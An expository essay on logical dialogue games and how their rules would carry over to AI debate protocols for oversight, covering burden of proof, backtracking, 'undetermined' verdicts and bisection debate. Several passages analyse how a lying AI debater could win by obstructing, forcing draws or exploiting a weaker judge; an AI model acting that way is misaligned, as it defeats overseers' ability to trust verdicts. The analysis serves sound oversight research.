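| Everything is F | The challenger picks an object | The speaker asserts that this object is F |
| Something is F | The challenger asks which | The speaker picks an object and asserts that it is F |

The rules for "and" and "or" differ only in who chooses which part is defended. The challenger chooses for "A and B", because the speaker has claimed both parts, and the speaker chooses for "A or B", because one part is enough. "Everything" works like a very long "and", and "something" like a very long "or". The challenger attacks "not A" by asserting A, and the speaker can respond only by trying to attack A.

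### When a player may answer

A second set of rules governs the order of play. In the constructive game they are as follows:

1. The proponent opens with the thesis. After that the players alternate, and each move challenges or answers an earlier one.
2. The proponent may assert a basic fact only after the opponent has asserted it. A basic fact is a statement without any of the six logical words, such as "Carl drinks".
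3. If several challenges are still open, a player may answer only the latest.
4. A player may answer each challenge only once.
5. The opponent may challenge each of the proponent's assertions only once.

The proponent wins by leaving the opponent without a legal move. A challenge to a negation has no answer, so it stays open for the rest of the game.

The rule about basic facts prevents the proponent from winning by asserting something convenient. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) explains, the opponent makes assertions only when challenging what the proponent has said. A proponent who can always win must therefore be able to do so from the thesis alone, whatever the facts are. The encyclopedia traces the idea to Plato's *Gorgias*, in which the best support for a claim is that the opponent has already conceded it. Critics object that the games are too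 formal to count as real dialogues, since neither player can ask whether Carl drinks or why.

In the classical game, rules 3 and 4 apply only to the opponent. The proponent may return to any earlier challenge and answer it again, which is called *backtracking*.

### Playing out "p or not p"

Let *p* be any basic fact. Both versions of the game begin with the same four moves.

| Move | Player | Statement | Purpose |
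|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proponent | *p* or not *p* | States the thesis |
| 1 | Opponent | Which? | Challenges move 0 |
| 2 | Proponent | Not *p* | Answers move 1 |
| 3 | Opponent | *p* | Challenges move 2 |
| 4 (classical game only) | Proponent | *p* | Answers move 1 again |

At move 2 the proponent has to choose "not *p*", because the opponent has not yet asserted *p*. The opponent then challenges "not *p*" by asserting *p*. In the constructive game the proponent now loses, because the rules allow no answer to a challenge to a "not", and *p* is a basic fact with no logical word to attack. The opponent's assertion would allow the proponent to say *p* as a new answer to move 1, but the proponent has already answered that challenge and it is no longer the latest.

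In the classical game, the proponent goes back to move 1 and says *p*. The opponent cannot challenge a basic fact and has already challenged everything else, so the proponent wins. Neither player has found out whether *p* is true. The proponent denied *p*, waited for the opponent to assert it, and then repeated the assertion.

In *Dialogical Logic*, the logician Jesse Alama (2009) finds it unpleasant that the rule for "or" appears to give the speaker a free choice, while the rule about basic facts takes it away. The conflict doesn't change who wins, though. Alama thinks the opponent should still win if the proponent could start with *p*. The proponent would have no support for it.

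The proponent does win the constructive game for "not both *p* and not *p*". The opponent challenges this by asserting "*p* and not *p*". The proponent asks for the first half and gets *p*, asks for the second half and gets "not *p*", and then challenges "not *p*" by repeating *p*. The opponent has no reply. This works because the constructive rules let the proponent challenge the same statement twice, though not answer the same challenge twice.

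### The drinker formula

The drinker formula is the claim that there is someone in the bar such that, if he drinks, everyone in the bar drinks. It is true in classical logic for any bar that isn't empty, although it sounds absurd. Classical logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. So if somebody in the bar doesn't drink, he fits the description, because "he drinks" is false. If everyone drinks, then anyone in the bar fits it.

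In the classical game, the proponent can defend the formula without knowing anything about the bar.

| Move | Player | Statement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proponent | Someone is such that, if he drinks, everyone drinks | States the thesis |
| 1 | Opponent | Who? | Challenges move 0 |
| 2 | Proponent | If Carl drinks, everyone drinks | Answers move 1 |
| 3 | Opponent | Carl drinks | Challenges move 2 |
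| 4 | Proponent | Everyone drinks | Answers move 3 |
| 5 | Opponent | What about Dave? | Challenges move 4 |
| 6 | Proponent | If Dave drinks, everyone drinks | Answers move 1 again |
| 7 | Opponent | Dave drinks | Challenges move 6 |
| 8 | Proponent | Dave drinks | Answers move 5 |

The constructive game stops after move 5. The proponent would have to say that Dave drinks, but the opponent has said this only of Carl. Any opponent who asks about someone other than Carl wins.

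In the classical game, the proponent responds to the question about Dave by withdrawing Carl and naming Dave instead. The opponent's only legal move is then to assert that Dave drinks, which is what the proponent needed for move 5. If the opponent had asked about somebody else, the proponent could have switched to that person, or answered immediately if that person was Carl.

Both people the proponent names may be incorrect witnesses. Suppose that Carl and Dave drink and a third customer, Erin, doesn't. Then "if Carl drinks, everyone drinks" is false, and so is the same claim about Dave. The only correct witness is Erin, whom neither player has mentioned. The proponent has successfully defended the true claim that a witness exists without naming a correct one.

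*The True Concurrency of Herbrand's Theorem* (Alcolei, Clairambault and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of this game in which the players only choose people and make no claims about who drinks. The proponent picks Carl, the opponent picks Dave, the proponent backtracks and picks Dave, and the opponent picks Erin. The proponent is now committed to at least one of two statements being true: "Carl doesn't drink or Dave does", or "Dave doesn't drink or Erin does". If Dave drinks, the first is true, and if he doesn't, the second is.

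### From winning strategies to proofs

Winning a single game proves little about the thesis. Take "Carl drinks, and if Carl drinks then Carl drinks", which is false whenever Carl is sober. If the opponent asks for the second half, the proponent asserts it, the opponent challenges it with "Carl drinks", and the proponent wins by repeating those words. But if the opponent asks for the first half, the proponent can't say anything. A proponent can also lose with a valid thesis by choosing the wrong half of an "or". Logicians therefore look for a *winning strategy*, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does.

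A winning strategy has the structure of a proof. Consider the thesis "If it isn't Monday or the shop is shut, then, if it is Monday, the shop is shut". The opponent challenges this by asserting that it isn't Monday or the shop is shut. The proponent answers that, if it is Monday, the shop is shut. The opponent says that it is Monday. The proponent asks which half of the "or" the opponent wants to defend before answering.

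- If the opponent says that it isn't Monday, the proponent challenges this by saying that it is. The opponent has already asserted as much and has no reply.
- If the opponent says that the shop is shut, the proponent repeats it, which answers the open challenge.

An ordinary proof would go through the same two cases. In general, a strategy branches wherever the opponent has a choice, and each branch needs its own argument.

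In 1985 Walter Felscher proved that this match is exact for the constructive game, giving algorithms that turn any winning strategy into a proof in constructive logic and any such proof into a winning strategy. Lorenz had claimed the equivalence earlier, but his argument had gaps, according to *A curious dialogical logic and its composition problem* (Alama and Uckelman, 2010). Forster, Kirst and Wehr have since verified a version of the result with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, in *Completeness Theorems for First-Order Logic Analysed in Constructive Type Theory* (2020). A similar equivalence holds between the classical game and classical proofs.

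A strategy shows that the thesis is a theorem and also records how to defend it, move by move, as Waddington, Gheorghiu and Pym (2026) emphasise in *Inferentialist Game Semantics*. Their games use a fixed set of inference rules, and the opponent doesn't have to be a rival. In their main example, a small Sudoku puzzle, the opponent represents the puzzle's rules and grants only what they allow.

Checking who won a game is much easier than checking whether a player has a winning strategy. Under the rules above, though, a game can go on forever. Suppose the thesis is "If not everyone is a non-drinker, then someone drinks". The opponent asserts that not everyone is a non-drinker, and the proponent challenges this by asserting that everyone is a non-drinker. The opponent asks about Dave, the proponent says that Dave doesn't drink, and the opponent says that he does. The proponent now has a witness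 for "someone drinks", but can't use it in the constructive game, because the latest open challenge is the one about Dave, which has no answer. The proponent can only repeat the original challenge, and the players may repeat these moves forever without either of them winning. In the classical game, the proponent can return to the opponent's challenge to the thesis, answer that someone drinks, and win by naming Dave.

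In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each player starts by announcing a number that limits how often that player may repeat a move, so every game ends and anyone can see who won. But no algorithm can decide, for every thesis that uses "all" and "some", whether the proponent has a winning strategy. Such an algorithm would also decide which statements are theorems, which logicians have proved impossible.

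### How much depends on the small print

Alama and Uckelman show that letting both players revise their answers, which might seem fairer, can leave the proponent unable to be sure of winning even with a logical truth such as "If *p* and *q*, then *p*". Their game keeps only the rule about basic facts and the limit on the opponent's challenges. The opponent grants "*p* and *q*" and, when the proponent asks for the first half, asserts *p*. The proponent repeats *p* and ought to win, but the opponent can keep giving the same answer to the same question forever. No strategy can win in this game if it ever leads the opponent to answer a question.

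The classical game avoids this by restricting the opponent. In one version, described by Alama and Uckelman, the opponent may respond only to the proponent's latest statement, while the proponent can still backtrack. Adding the same restriction to the constructive game does not change which theses the proponent can always defend.

Such small changes produce different logics, which raises the question of what the games explain. Alama suspects that the results come from fiddling with the rules and have little to do with the real difference between classical and constructive logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, about Lorenzen's project, that having a dialogue game isn't enough to justify constructive logic, because classical logic has one too. A defender of constructive logic also needs a reason to prefer the stricter rules. Felscher tried to provide one by analysing what it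 means to contend something, to assume it, and to make a relevant reply.

### Where the witness comes from

The constructive rules guarantee that a proof of "something is F" provides a witness. Suppose the proponent has a winning strategy for this thesis. The opponent's only possible first move is to ask which thing is F. Since the opponent hasn't asserted anything, the proponent has nothing to attack and must answer immediately by naming an object, *t*, and can never change that answer. The rest of the strategy has to deal with every possible challenge to the claim that *t* is F, so it is a winning strategy for that claim. The proponent's second move therefore names the witness. By the same reasoning, a winning strategy for "A or B" contains a winning strategy for A or one for B.

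This applies when the proponent makes the claim outright. If the thesis is "If something is F, then something is G", the proponent can first ask the opponent for something that is F. The strategy is then a method for turning the opponent's example into an example of something that is G.

A classical proof may provide several candidates instead of a single witness. Suppose people are sitting around a table, and the claim is that for at least one of them, if he drinks, the person on his left drinks too. Let Carl be anyone at the table and Dave the person on his left. If Dave drinks, Carl is a witness. If Dave doesn't, Dave is a witness. The proof gives us two candidates, at least one of whom must be a witness, and we can find out which by checking whether Dave drinks.

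Herbrand's theorem guarantees a finite list of candidates like this whenever classical logic proves a claim of the form "something is F" and F contains no further "all" or "some". Alcolei and colleagues contrast this list with the single witness that constructive logic provides. In the drinker formula, F contains "everyone", so a fixed list of names isn't enough. The candidates are Carl and whoever the opponent asks about next.

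### Looking up the facts

In the 1960s, the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka developed a game that tests whether a statement is true in a particular situation, whereas Lorenzen's games test whether it can be defended in any situation. Logicians usually call the players Eloise, who starts as the defender, and Abelard, who starts as the attacker. (The names go back to the mid-1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*.) The defender chooses at each "or" and "some", the attacker chooses at each "and" and "all", and the players swap roles at each "not". Each choice leaves a simpler statement, until only a basic one remains. If that statement is true in the situation, the current defender wins. Otherwise, the attacker wins.

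In the bar with Carl, Dave and Erin, Eloise can defend the drinker formula without backtracking by choosing Erin, but she needs to know that Erin doesn't drink. She can defend "*p* or not *p*" by looking up whether *p* is true and choosing the true half. In every game of this kind, one of the players has a winning strategy. If we count every strategy that exists mathematically, Eloise has one exactly when the statement is true in classical logic.

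If Eloise has to compute her moves, she may have no computable winning strategy, even for a true statement. Take the statement that every computer program either halts after some number of steps or is still running after every number of steps. Abelard picks a program, and Eloise says whether it halts or runs forever. If she says it halts, she has to name a number of steps. If she says it runs forever, Abelard names one. They then run the program for that many steps to see who is right. The statement is true, and Eloise has a winning strategy, which is to answer correctly for each program. But an algorithm that did this could be used to determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do so.

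If she may backtrack, she has a very simple winning strategy. Whatever program Abelard picks, she says that it runs forever. Abelard then names a number of steps. If the program has halted by then, she goes back and says that it halts, using his number. If it is still running, she wins. She can win this way even when her claim is false, because the program may halt after more steps than Abelard named.

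### Coquand's game with backtracking

Thierry Coquand studied games in which facts are looked up, as in Hintikka's games, and backtracking is allowed. In *A semantics of evidence for classical arithmetic*, Coquand (1991) found such a game in Gerhard Gentzen's first proof that arithmetic is consistent, which Gentzen never published. A statement of arithmetic is classically true exactly when the player defending it has a winning strategy in this game.

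Coquand (2026) returns to the subject in *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic*, which reports two ideas he heard from the logician Stefano Berardi about thirty years ago. His introductory example is the claim that a function *f* from the natural numbers to the natural numbers has a smallest value. Eloise can ask for the value of *f* at any point but cannot see the whole function. Without backtracking, she would have to find the minimum from a finite number of values, which is impossible in general. With backtracking, she can start by guessing that the minimum is at 0, and whenever Abelard names a point where *f* is smaller, she moves her guess there. Each new guess has a smaller value, and natural numbers can't keep decreasing forever, so Abelard eventually fails to name a smaller one and she wins. Her last guess may still be wrong, because Abelard may have missed the true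 minimum.

Eloise never goes back to a guess she has given up. Coquand proved that a debate always ends if both players backtrack only in this simple way. As Federico Aschieri explains in *Game Semantics and the Geometry of Backtracking* (2015), Berardi and Ugo de'Liguoro later defined higher levels of backtracking. At the second level, a player may also change its mind about earlier changes of mind.

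An unreliable guess about where a function *f* takes its minimum can still lead to a reliable answer. Suppose that *f* takes the values 10, 8, 3 and 27 at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3. One player claims to know where the minimum is, and the other uses this claim to look for a point *n* where *f*(*n* + 1) is no smaller than *f*(*n*). The first player says 0, changes to 1 when the second objects that *f*(1) is smaller, and changes to 2 when the second objects that *f*(2) is smaller still. Since *f*(3) is not smaller than *f*(2), the second player has found a suitable point, 2. This answer is correct even if *f*(4) is 0 and the first player is wrong about the minimum. So a classical argument with backtracking can produce a sound witness, as long as the players can check the final claim by looking up values of *f*.

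Berardi showed that when a debate never ends, it is always possible to blame exactly one of the two players. He also argued that one way of using these games makes false statements winnable as well as true ones.

This happens in an extended game that Berardi, Marc Bezem and Coquand introduced in 1995, in which a player may choose a whole function as a move, not just a number. They wanted to give a computational meaning to the axiom of countable choice, which says roughly that if every number *x* has at least one suitable partner *y*, then some function picks a suitable partner for each *x*. Eloise starts with an arbitrary function. When Abelard names an *x* for which the function's value may be unsuitable, she backtracks and claims that this *x* has no suitable partner. Abelard has to reply with a partner, and she makes it her function's value at *x*. She wins once he names an *x* for which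 she has already corrected the value.

Abelard could avoid this forever by always naming a new *x*. To show that Eloise wins, Berardi, Bezem and Coquand assume that he is *continuous*, meaning that he looks at only finitely many values of her function before he replies. Under this assumption, he must eventually name an *x* that he has already named.

Berardi noticed that Eloise can also beat every continuous Abelard when she defends the following false statement:

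$$\exists f\,\forall x\,\exists y\;\bigl(f(x)=0 \text{ and } f(y)\neq 0\bigr)$$

It is the statement that some function is 0 everywhere but not 0 somewhere. Eloise first offers the function that is 1 everywhere. Abelard names a point, and she backtracks to a function that is 0 at the point 0 and 1 everywhere else. After his next reply, she changes the value at the point 1 to 0 as well, and so on. As soon as Abelard names a point where her current function is 0, she wins by naming a point where it is still 1.

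Abelard has to do this eventually because he can look at only finitely many values of a function before naming a point. If the function were 0 everywhere, he would find only zeros and name some point. Eloise's function will sooner or later be 0 at that point and at all the places he looks. He can't tell it apart from the function that is 0 everywhere, so he names the same point and loses. Without this restriction, he could always name the first point where her function isn't 0, and she would never win.

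Eloise can therefore win with the false statement only when players may choose functions and she has to beat only continuous opponents. The ordinary game, in which players choose numbers and Abelard may use any strategy, does not have this problem. Even in the extended game, Eloise has a strategy for defending the opposite statement. A debate between the two strategies never ends. By Berardi's first result, the player to blame is the defender of the false statement, who keeps going back to replace her opening move.

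A related example by Sergei Soloviev uses the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function in a large class called the primitive recursive functions. In one common version, its first four values are 1, 3, 7 and 61, and its fifth is far too long to write out. Eloise claims that for some input, the function's value is at least as large as every number. This is false, and Abelard could refute it by always naming a number one larger than the value at the input she chooses. But if he can use only primitive recursive strategies, Eloise can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the function's value is at least as large as his reply, and she wins. Coquand concludes that a player with more computing power can lead a weaker one to believe something false.

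## What each kind of game would reward in an oversight debate

Logicians built these games to explain proof and truth, and nobody seems to have published an analysis or experiment that compares the two kinds in AI debate. The closest work is *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, who score debates with an algorithm inspired by argumentation theory and train a language model to score well, but mention game semantics only in passing. What each kind of game would reward in an oversight debate therefore mostly has to be inferred from its rules.

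### Who has to find the crash

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a program can crash. The judge can run the program on any input but counts only crashes that happen within a second. Hintikka's and Coquand's games, in which players can look up the facts, fit this case better than Lorenzen's.

| Claim | Who must produce what | When the judge can stop | Who wins if nobody produces anything |
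|---|---|---|---|
| Some input crashes the program | The proponent must name an input that crashes it | After running the program on that input | The opponent |
| No input crashes the program | The opponent must name an input that crashes it | After running the program on that input | The proponent |
| Module A or module B leaks the key | The proponent must name a module and a run in which it leaks | After checking that run | The opponent |

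Backtracking doesn't change the outcome here. In Coquand's game, a proponent may withdraw a choice only after the opponent has replied to it, and the opponent doesn't need to reply to a fact that the judge can look up. A proponent who names a harmless input therefore loses immediately, as in the constructive game.

Whoever says that a crash exists has to find it. That is the proponent in the first row and the opponent in the second, so the overseer can't shift the burden by rewording the question. This suits a weak judge, because a crashing input may take weeks to find but only a second to check. Irving and colleagues compare such questions to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check even when hard to find. They match NP with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a single AI proposes solutions and a person judges them. So an AI that knows a crashing input doesn't need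 an opponent to establish its claim. Bowman wants debaters to back up factual claims similarly, for instance with code that the judge can run.

Testing the claim "No input crashes the program" does require an opponent, and the verdict is only as reliable as the opponent's search. As Bricman and colleagues point out, failing to find a counterexample proves the claim only if the search was exhaustive. A cluster that tests a million inputs a second needs 72 minutes to try every input to a program that takes one 32-bit number, but about 585,000 years if the program takes two. For most programs, a win for the proponent shows only that this opponent found no crash in the time it had.

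Such a win does establish what Bricman and colleagues call the *bounded defensibility* of a set of arguments. This is the amount of computing effort the arguments can withstand before someone defeats them, given limits on time, the number of attempts and the debaters' reasoning ability. A judge could report that the claim survived a thousand hours of search by a strong opponent and leave the overseer to decide whether that is enough.

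Both games are less cautious. If nobody names a crash, the debater who said there wasn't one wins, so a weak opponent may be enough to get a dangerous program released. Existing debate protocols have similar defaults. Barnes and colleagues explain that under the rules OpenAI used in 2019, the judge assumes an argument is correct if the other debater can't show a flaw in it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which one debater makes a series of claims about a computation, and a cross-examiner can stop the debate to dispute any of them. If the cross-examiner never does, the first debater wins.

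The overseer could reverse the default and demand a proof from the debater who says that nothing crashes the program. In constructive logic, anyone who asserts a claim about all cases needs a method that works for every one of them, which is much more than a debater needs to win a single game. But proofs about real programs take a lot of work, and under this rule the overseer would reject many programs that never crash.

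Barnes and colleagues had another reason for not putting the whole burden on one side. Their honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack a dishonest argument than when they presented a case of their own. They therefore wanted each debater to build an argument and to attack one.

### Knowing that a module leaks but not which one

A debater can have good grounds for saying that module A or module B leaked the key without knowing which one did. Suppose the key has appeared online, and both debaters accept that only these two modules ever handled it. They then agree that if A didn't leak the key, B did. Lorenzen's games are the better model here, because the debaters are arguing from what they have agreed, without looking anything up.

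The proponent claims that A or B leaked the key, and the opponent asks which. Before answering, the proponent uses the agreed statement. It says "A didn't leak it", which challenges the opponent to say that B did. The opponent has two possible replies:

- If the opponent says that B leaked the key, the proponent repeats this as its answer to "Which?" and wins under either set of rules.
- If the opponent disputes the denial by saying that A leaked the key, the classical rules let the proponent go back to "Which?", answer "A", and win. The constructive rules don't. The latest open challenge is now the one to "A didn't leak it", which has no answer, so the proponent loses.

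The constructive result looks absurd in an investigation, because the opponent wins after saying that A leaked the key, which is enough to make the proponent's claim true. In logic, the opponent's statement is only a supposition that tests the proponent's denial, but a judge in a real debate would probably take it as an admission. An overseer who wants constructive standards would therefore do better to ask for a named module and evidence against it than to copy the rules move by move.

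The strict standard is still useful here. The proponent has shown that the key is compromised, which is reason enough to replace it, but hasn't shown which module to repair. If the judge can run a test that settles whether A leaked the key, the two logics agree again, because the proponent can then name the culprit whatever the result. If A didn't leak the key, B did.

### When a debater may change its answer

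Irving and colleagues take the strict view. In their account of optimal play, the debaters follow a single line of argument, and a debater who switches to another admits defeat. This amounts to a ban on backtracking, although they don't call it that, and it keeps debates short. They accept that the ban would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other, but they are describing the end of training, when each debater is supposed to start with the best argument available.

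In the holiday example, the ban makes sense because the answer must be a witness. The client needs a destination, so a debater who replaces Alaska with Hawaii has conceded that Alaska was the wrong answer. Other questions are only about whether a witness exists. Suppose a company has split a key between two modules, and an attacker needs both parts. The key is secure if at least one module never leaks.

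The proponent claims that at least one of two modules, A and B, is safe, and names A. The opponent finds a run in which A leaks. Without backtracking, the proponent loses, even if B is safe. With backtracking, the proponent can switch to B, and the opponent has to find a leak there as well. Backtracking makes the debate a fairer test of the original claim, which was not specifically about A.

Some theoretical work supports letting debaters change their minds. In the model of *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), a debater's position says which of several propositions are true. If an argument rules the position out, the debater moves to a similar one. A strategy that leads to frequent changes may be an effective way to reach the truth eventually. A debater may even reach the true position by making an argument that rules out its own. An argumentation game in the *Online Handbook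 of Argumentation for AI* (2020) makes second attempts part of the rules. A proponent who loses one line of defence has not lost the game and may look for another. OpenAI's rules allowed a more limited repair, in which a debater could concede an objection and have it added to their argument.

Liars benefit from second attempts too. A ban on backtracking would at least hold evasive debaters, like those in OpenAI's early experiments, to their answers. It would also give a liar's opponent fewer chances to make a mistake.

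For example, suppose the company splits the key among several modules, and the opponent has an independent 90% chance of finding a leak in each leaky module. All the modules leak if the claim is false, and exactly one is safe if it is true. In the latter case, the proponent doesn't know which module is safe and picks one at random.

| Modules | Rule | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
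|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No backtracking | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | Backtracking | 0% | 19% |
| 10 | No backtracking | 81% | 10% |
| 10 | Backtracking | 0% | 65% |

Backtracking prevents every false rejection, because the opponent can't find a leak in the safe module. But a false claim now survives if the opponent misses the leak in any one module, and with ten modules the opponent has ten chances to miss one.

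All these errors come from the debaters' limited computing power. If the proponent could analyse the modules completely, it would name the safe one first and wouldn't need to backtrack. If the opponent could do the same, it would find every leak, and no false claim would survive under either rule. When neither debater can do this, a ban on backtracking penalises the proponent for not knowing which module is safe, while allowing backtracking lets it benefit from leaks that the opponent can't find.

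Coquand's warning that a stronger player can mislead a weaker one applies most to the second case. Debaters are often copies of the same model, so neither is stronger overall, but naming a module is still much easier than finding a leak in it. Some protocols try to remove this disadvantage. For example, the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lets an honest critic find a flawed claim efficiently.

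An overseer can allow backtracking for some claims and forbid it for others. If a debater mistypes an input that crashes a program, the judge can safely let the debater try again, because no number of attempts will crash a program that never crashes. The extra attempts only take up the judge's time. Second attempts are risky when a claim, such as "this module never leaks", wins if the opponent fails to find a counterexample. If the judge allows them for such a claim, the verdict supports only the claim that some module is safe, and it is not a reason to trust the module that the proponent named last.

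### A certain claim without a witness

Suppose that a server will put 10,001 requests into 10,000 slots tomorrow. A debater can prove that at least two requests will share a slot, because there are more requests than slots, but nobody can yet say which two. A judge who requires the debater to name them will reject a true claim.

Coquand's game wouldn't help the debater here, even though this looks like an argument for classical rules. "Two requests share a slot" is a plain existence claim, so the proponent has to name a pair that shares one, with or without backtracking. The argument is also valid in constructive logic, because it provides a method for finding the pair. Once the server has assigned the slots, anyone can go through the requests until a slot repeats, which takes at most 10,001 steps. The only obstacle is a judge who wants the pair immediately. A more reasonable rule would also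 let the debater give a method for finding the pair, together with an argument that the method works.

That is less satisfying when the method is too slow to use. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any file into a string of 256 bits. There are more possible files than strings, so at least two files must produce the same string. Nobody is known to have found such a pair, and the obvious search would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An overseer who asks whether a pair exists should be told yes, but an overseer who asks whether an attacker could exploit one needs to know whether anyone can find it.

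A debater without a witness can also make the weaker claim that the requests can't all have different slots, instead of claiming that two of them share a slot. To dispute this under the constructive rules, the opponent has to assert that all the requests have different slots. The proponent then asks for the slot of each request in turn. The opponent has to repeat a slot by the 10,001st answer at the latest, and the judge can stop there.

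The burden has moved to the opponent, and the overseer can tell from the wording not to expect an example. Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that every theorem of classical arithmetic has a restatement of this kind that constructive logic can prove. So constructive rules can let a debater make a sound argument without an example, while requiring it to say plainly whether it has an example or only an argument.

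### "Undetermined" as a third verdict

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, argues that an AI system should refuse to give a verdict when nobody has produced a crash, a proof or a usable method. The proposal was inspired by L. E. J. Brouwer, the mathematician who founded intuitionism, and covers high-stakes uses such as medical triage and political information. The system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise, it must answer "undetermined". The certificate must contain evidence that an auditor can check, along with its source, date and scope.

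Jülich imagines people asking a chatbot whether a minister is corrupt. The chatbot scores the public evidence from 0 to 1 and may assert that the minister is corrupt only if the score is at least 0.7. After the first newspaper reports, it can establish only that the score lies between 0.42 and 0.81, so it answers "undetermined". An official inquiry then finds that the minister took payments. The range narrows to 0.76–0.84, so the chatbot may assert the claim. If the inquiry had cleared the minister and the range had fallen to 0.12–0.29, the chatbot could have denied the claim.

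However, the rule for denial seems too generous. It would let the chatbot deny the claim if the score lay between 0.5 and 0.6, which does little to clear the minister. A debate judge would need a separate standard for each side, so that failing to prove a crash does not count as proving there is none.

Jülich also shows why the third answer can't always be avoided. A system that always asserts or denies, and always has a valid certificate for its answer, is a procedure for deciding every question within its scope. Turing's result rules out such a procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program ever crashes, if there is no limit on the program's inputs or running time. With limits, a procedure exists in principle but may take 585,000 years. A judge therefore can't safely promise a certified verdict in every crash debate.

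The system must also give its reason for not deciding. Jülich lists four:

- The evidence is too weak to support either answer.
- The claim falls outside the agreed scope, or nobody can verify a source.
- The system's calculations don't settle the question.
- The system may have been able to find a certificate, but ran out of its computing budget.

In a crash debate, this would tell the overseer whether to pay for a longer search or look for a different kind of evidence.

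Jülich discusses what AI systems tell the public, not debaters competing for reward. In training, a verdict of "undetermined" has to give each debater some score, and that score affects how they argue. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) sets out the usual scoring for two debaters. The proposer suggests an answer and loses if the judge settles on a different one, so the responder tries to make that happen. If "undetermined" counted as a different answer, the responder could win by leaving the judge confused.

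Other ways of scoring an "undetermined" verdict also have problems. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. A liar who argues openly wins 10% of the time and otherwise loses. A liar who obstructs the debate gets an "undetermined" verdict 60% of the time and otherwise loses. The table gives the liar's average score under these invented figures.

| How "undetermined" counts | Liar argues openly | Liar obstructs |
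|---|---|---|
| As a draw, worth 0 to each debater | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| As a loss for both | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| As a loss for the proponent, when the liar is the proponent | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| As a loss for the proponent, when the liar is the opponent | −0.8 | +0.2 |

If an undecided verdict counts as a draw, a lying debater does better by obstructing. Bowman's scheme carries this risk, because neither debater gains anything when the judge stays at 50–50. Counting an undecided verdict as a loss for both debaters removes the incentive to obstruct, but it also punishes an honest debater for the liar's obstruction. Kovarik's objection in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* also applies, because an honest debater may keep quiet about a flaw that is hard to explain. Counting it as a loss for the proponent alone stops proponents from obstructing but gives opponents a strong reason to obstruct.

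A draw does have one clear advantage in the crash debate. With only two verdicts, the debater who says that nothing crashes the program earns a full point if the other debater finds nothing. If that outcome is a draw, the first debater has to find a proof to earn the point, and its opponent still has an incentive to look for a crash. This works best if the judge can tell a fruitless search from an obstructed one, and the reasons on Jülich's list might help. But the debaters would then have an incentive to argue about whose fault the indecision was. Berardi's method of assigning blame wouldn't settle the argument, because it applies to debates that never end, not to ones a judge has cut short.

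Jülich warns that companies could manipulate how often their systems abstain, for instance by narrowing the scope of the questions or cutting the computing budget. Outsiders should therefore be able to audit these settings, and companies shouldn't be able to change them unnoticed. Debaters could manipulate how often they draw in a similar way if they could choose how broad a claim to defend or how long to search. A debater with a weak case could force a draw by picking a claim too broad to settle within the search budget. To prevent this, the overseer would have to fix the claim, the budget and the standard of evidence before the debate begins.

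## Winning conditions in protocols with mathematical guarantees

Theorists can avoid the question of what a judge should believe by making the winning condition an algorithm. This algorithm, the *verifier*, reads some or all of the debate and runs a few simple checks to determine the winner. One check may be to ask a person a single small question, but the person never has to weigh up the whole debate. Because the rule is precise, theorists can prove which claims let an honest debater win and how much computation that debater needs.

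A proof that a debate protocol gives correct verdicts has two parts. *Completeness* means an honest debater can win with a true claim whatever its opponent does, which rules out false rejections. *Soundness* means an honest opponent can defeat a false claim however the other debater defends it, which rules out false acceptances.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a computation is too long for the judge to follow, although each step is easy to check. Alice claims that it ends in a certain result, and Bob disagrees. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, settle the dispute with a classic method from complexity theory:

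1. Alice states what the computation looked like halfway through.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake.
3. They repeat this on the half that Bob chose, until a single step remains.
4. The judge checks that step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

(The boxed version of the protocol in their paper swaps the two halves at step 3, but the proof works only if the debate continues in the half that Bob disputes.)

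For example, a 16-step computation starts with the number 7. Each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. After 16 steps the number is 1, but Alice claims it is 4.

| Steps in dispute | Alice's claim | Her midpoint | Correct midpoint | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 becomes 4 | 40 after step 8 | 40 | Second |
| 9–16 | 40 becomes 4 | 10 after step 12 | 16 | First |
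| 9–12 | 40 becomes 10 | 10 after step 10 | 10 | Second |
| 11–12 | 10 becomes 10 | 5 after step 11 | 5 | Second |

Only step 12 remains, and Alice has committed to the claim that it turns 5 into 10. The judge checks only this step out of the 16 steps. Alice loses because 5 is odd and should become 16.

Telling the truth about three of the four midpoints didn't help Alice, because a false claim about the whole always leaves a false claim about one of the halves, as with Demski's list of numbers. If she had claimed that the result was 1, she could have named the correct midpoint every time, and the last step would have been right whichever halves Bob picked.

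In the terms of the logicians' dialogue games, Alice claims that some midpoint makes both halves correct, so she chooses the midpoint and Bob chooses one of the halves. She can't backtrack by changing a midpoint afterwards.

Each extra round doubles the length of the computation that the debate can check, so 100 rounds are enough for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The judge has to read the states that Alice describes, so the computation can't use too much memory, but it can run for a very long time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with *polynomial* memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. Cross-examination extends this to a larger class called NEXP.

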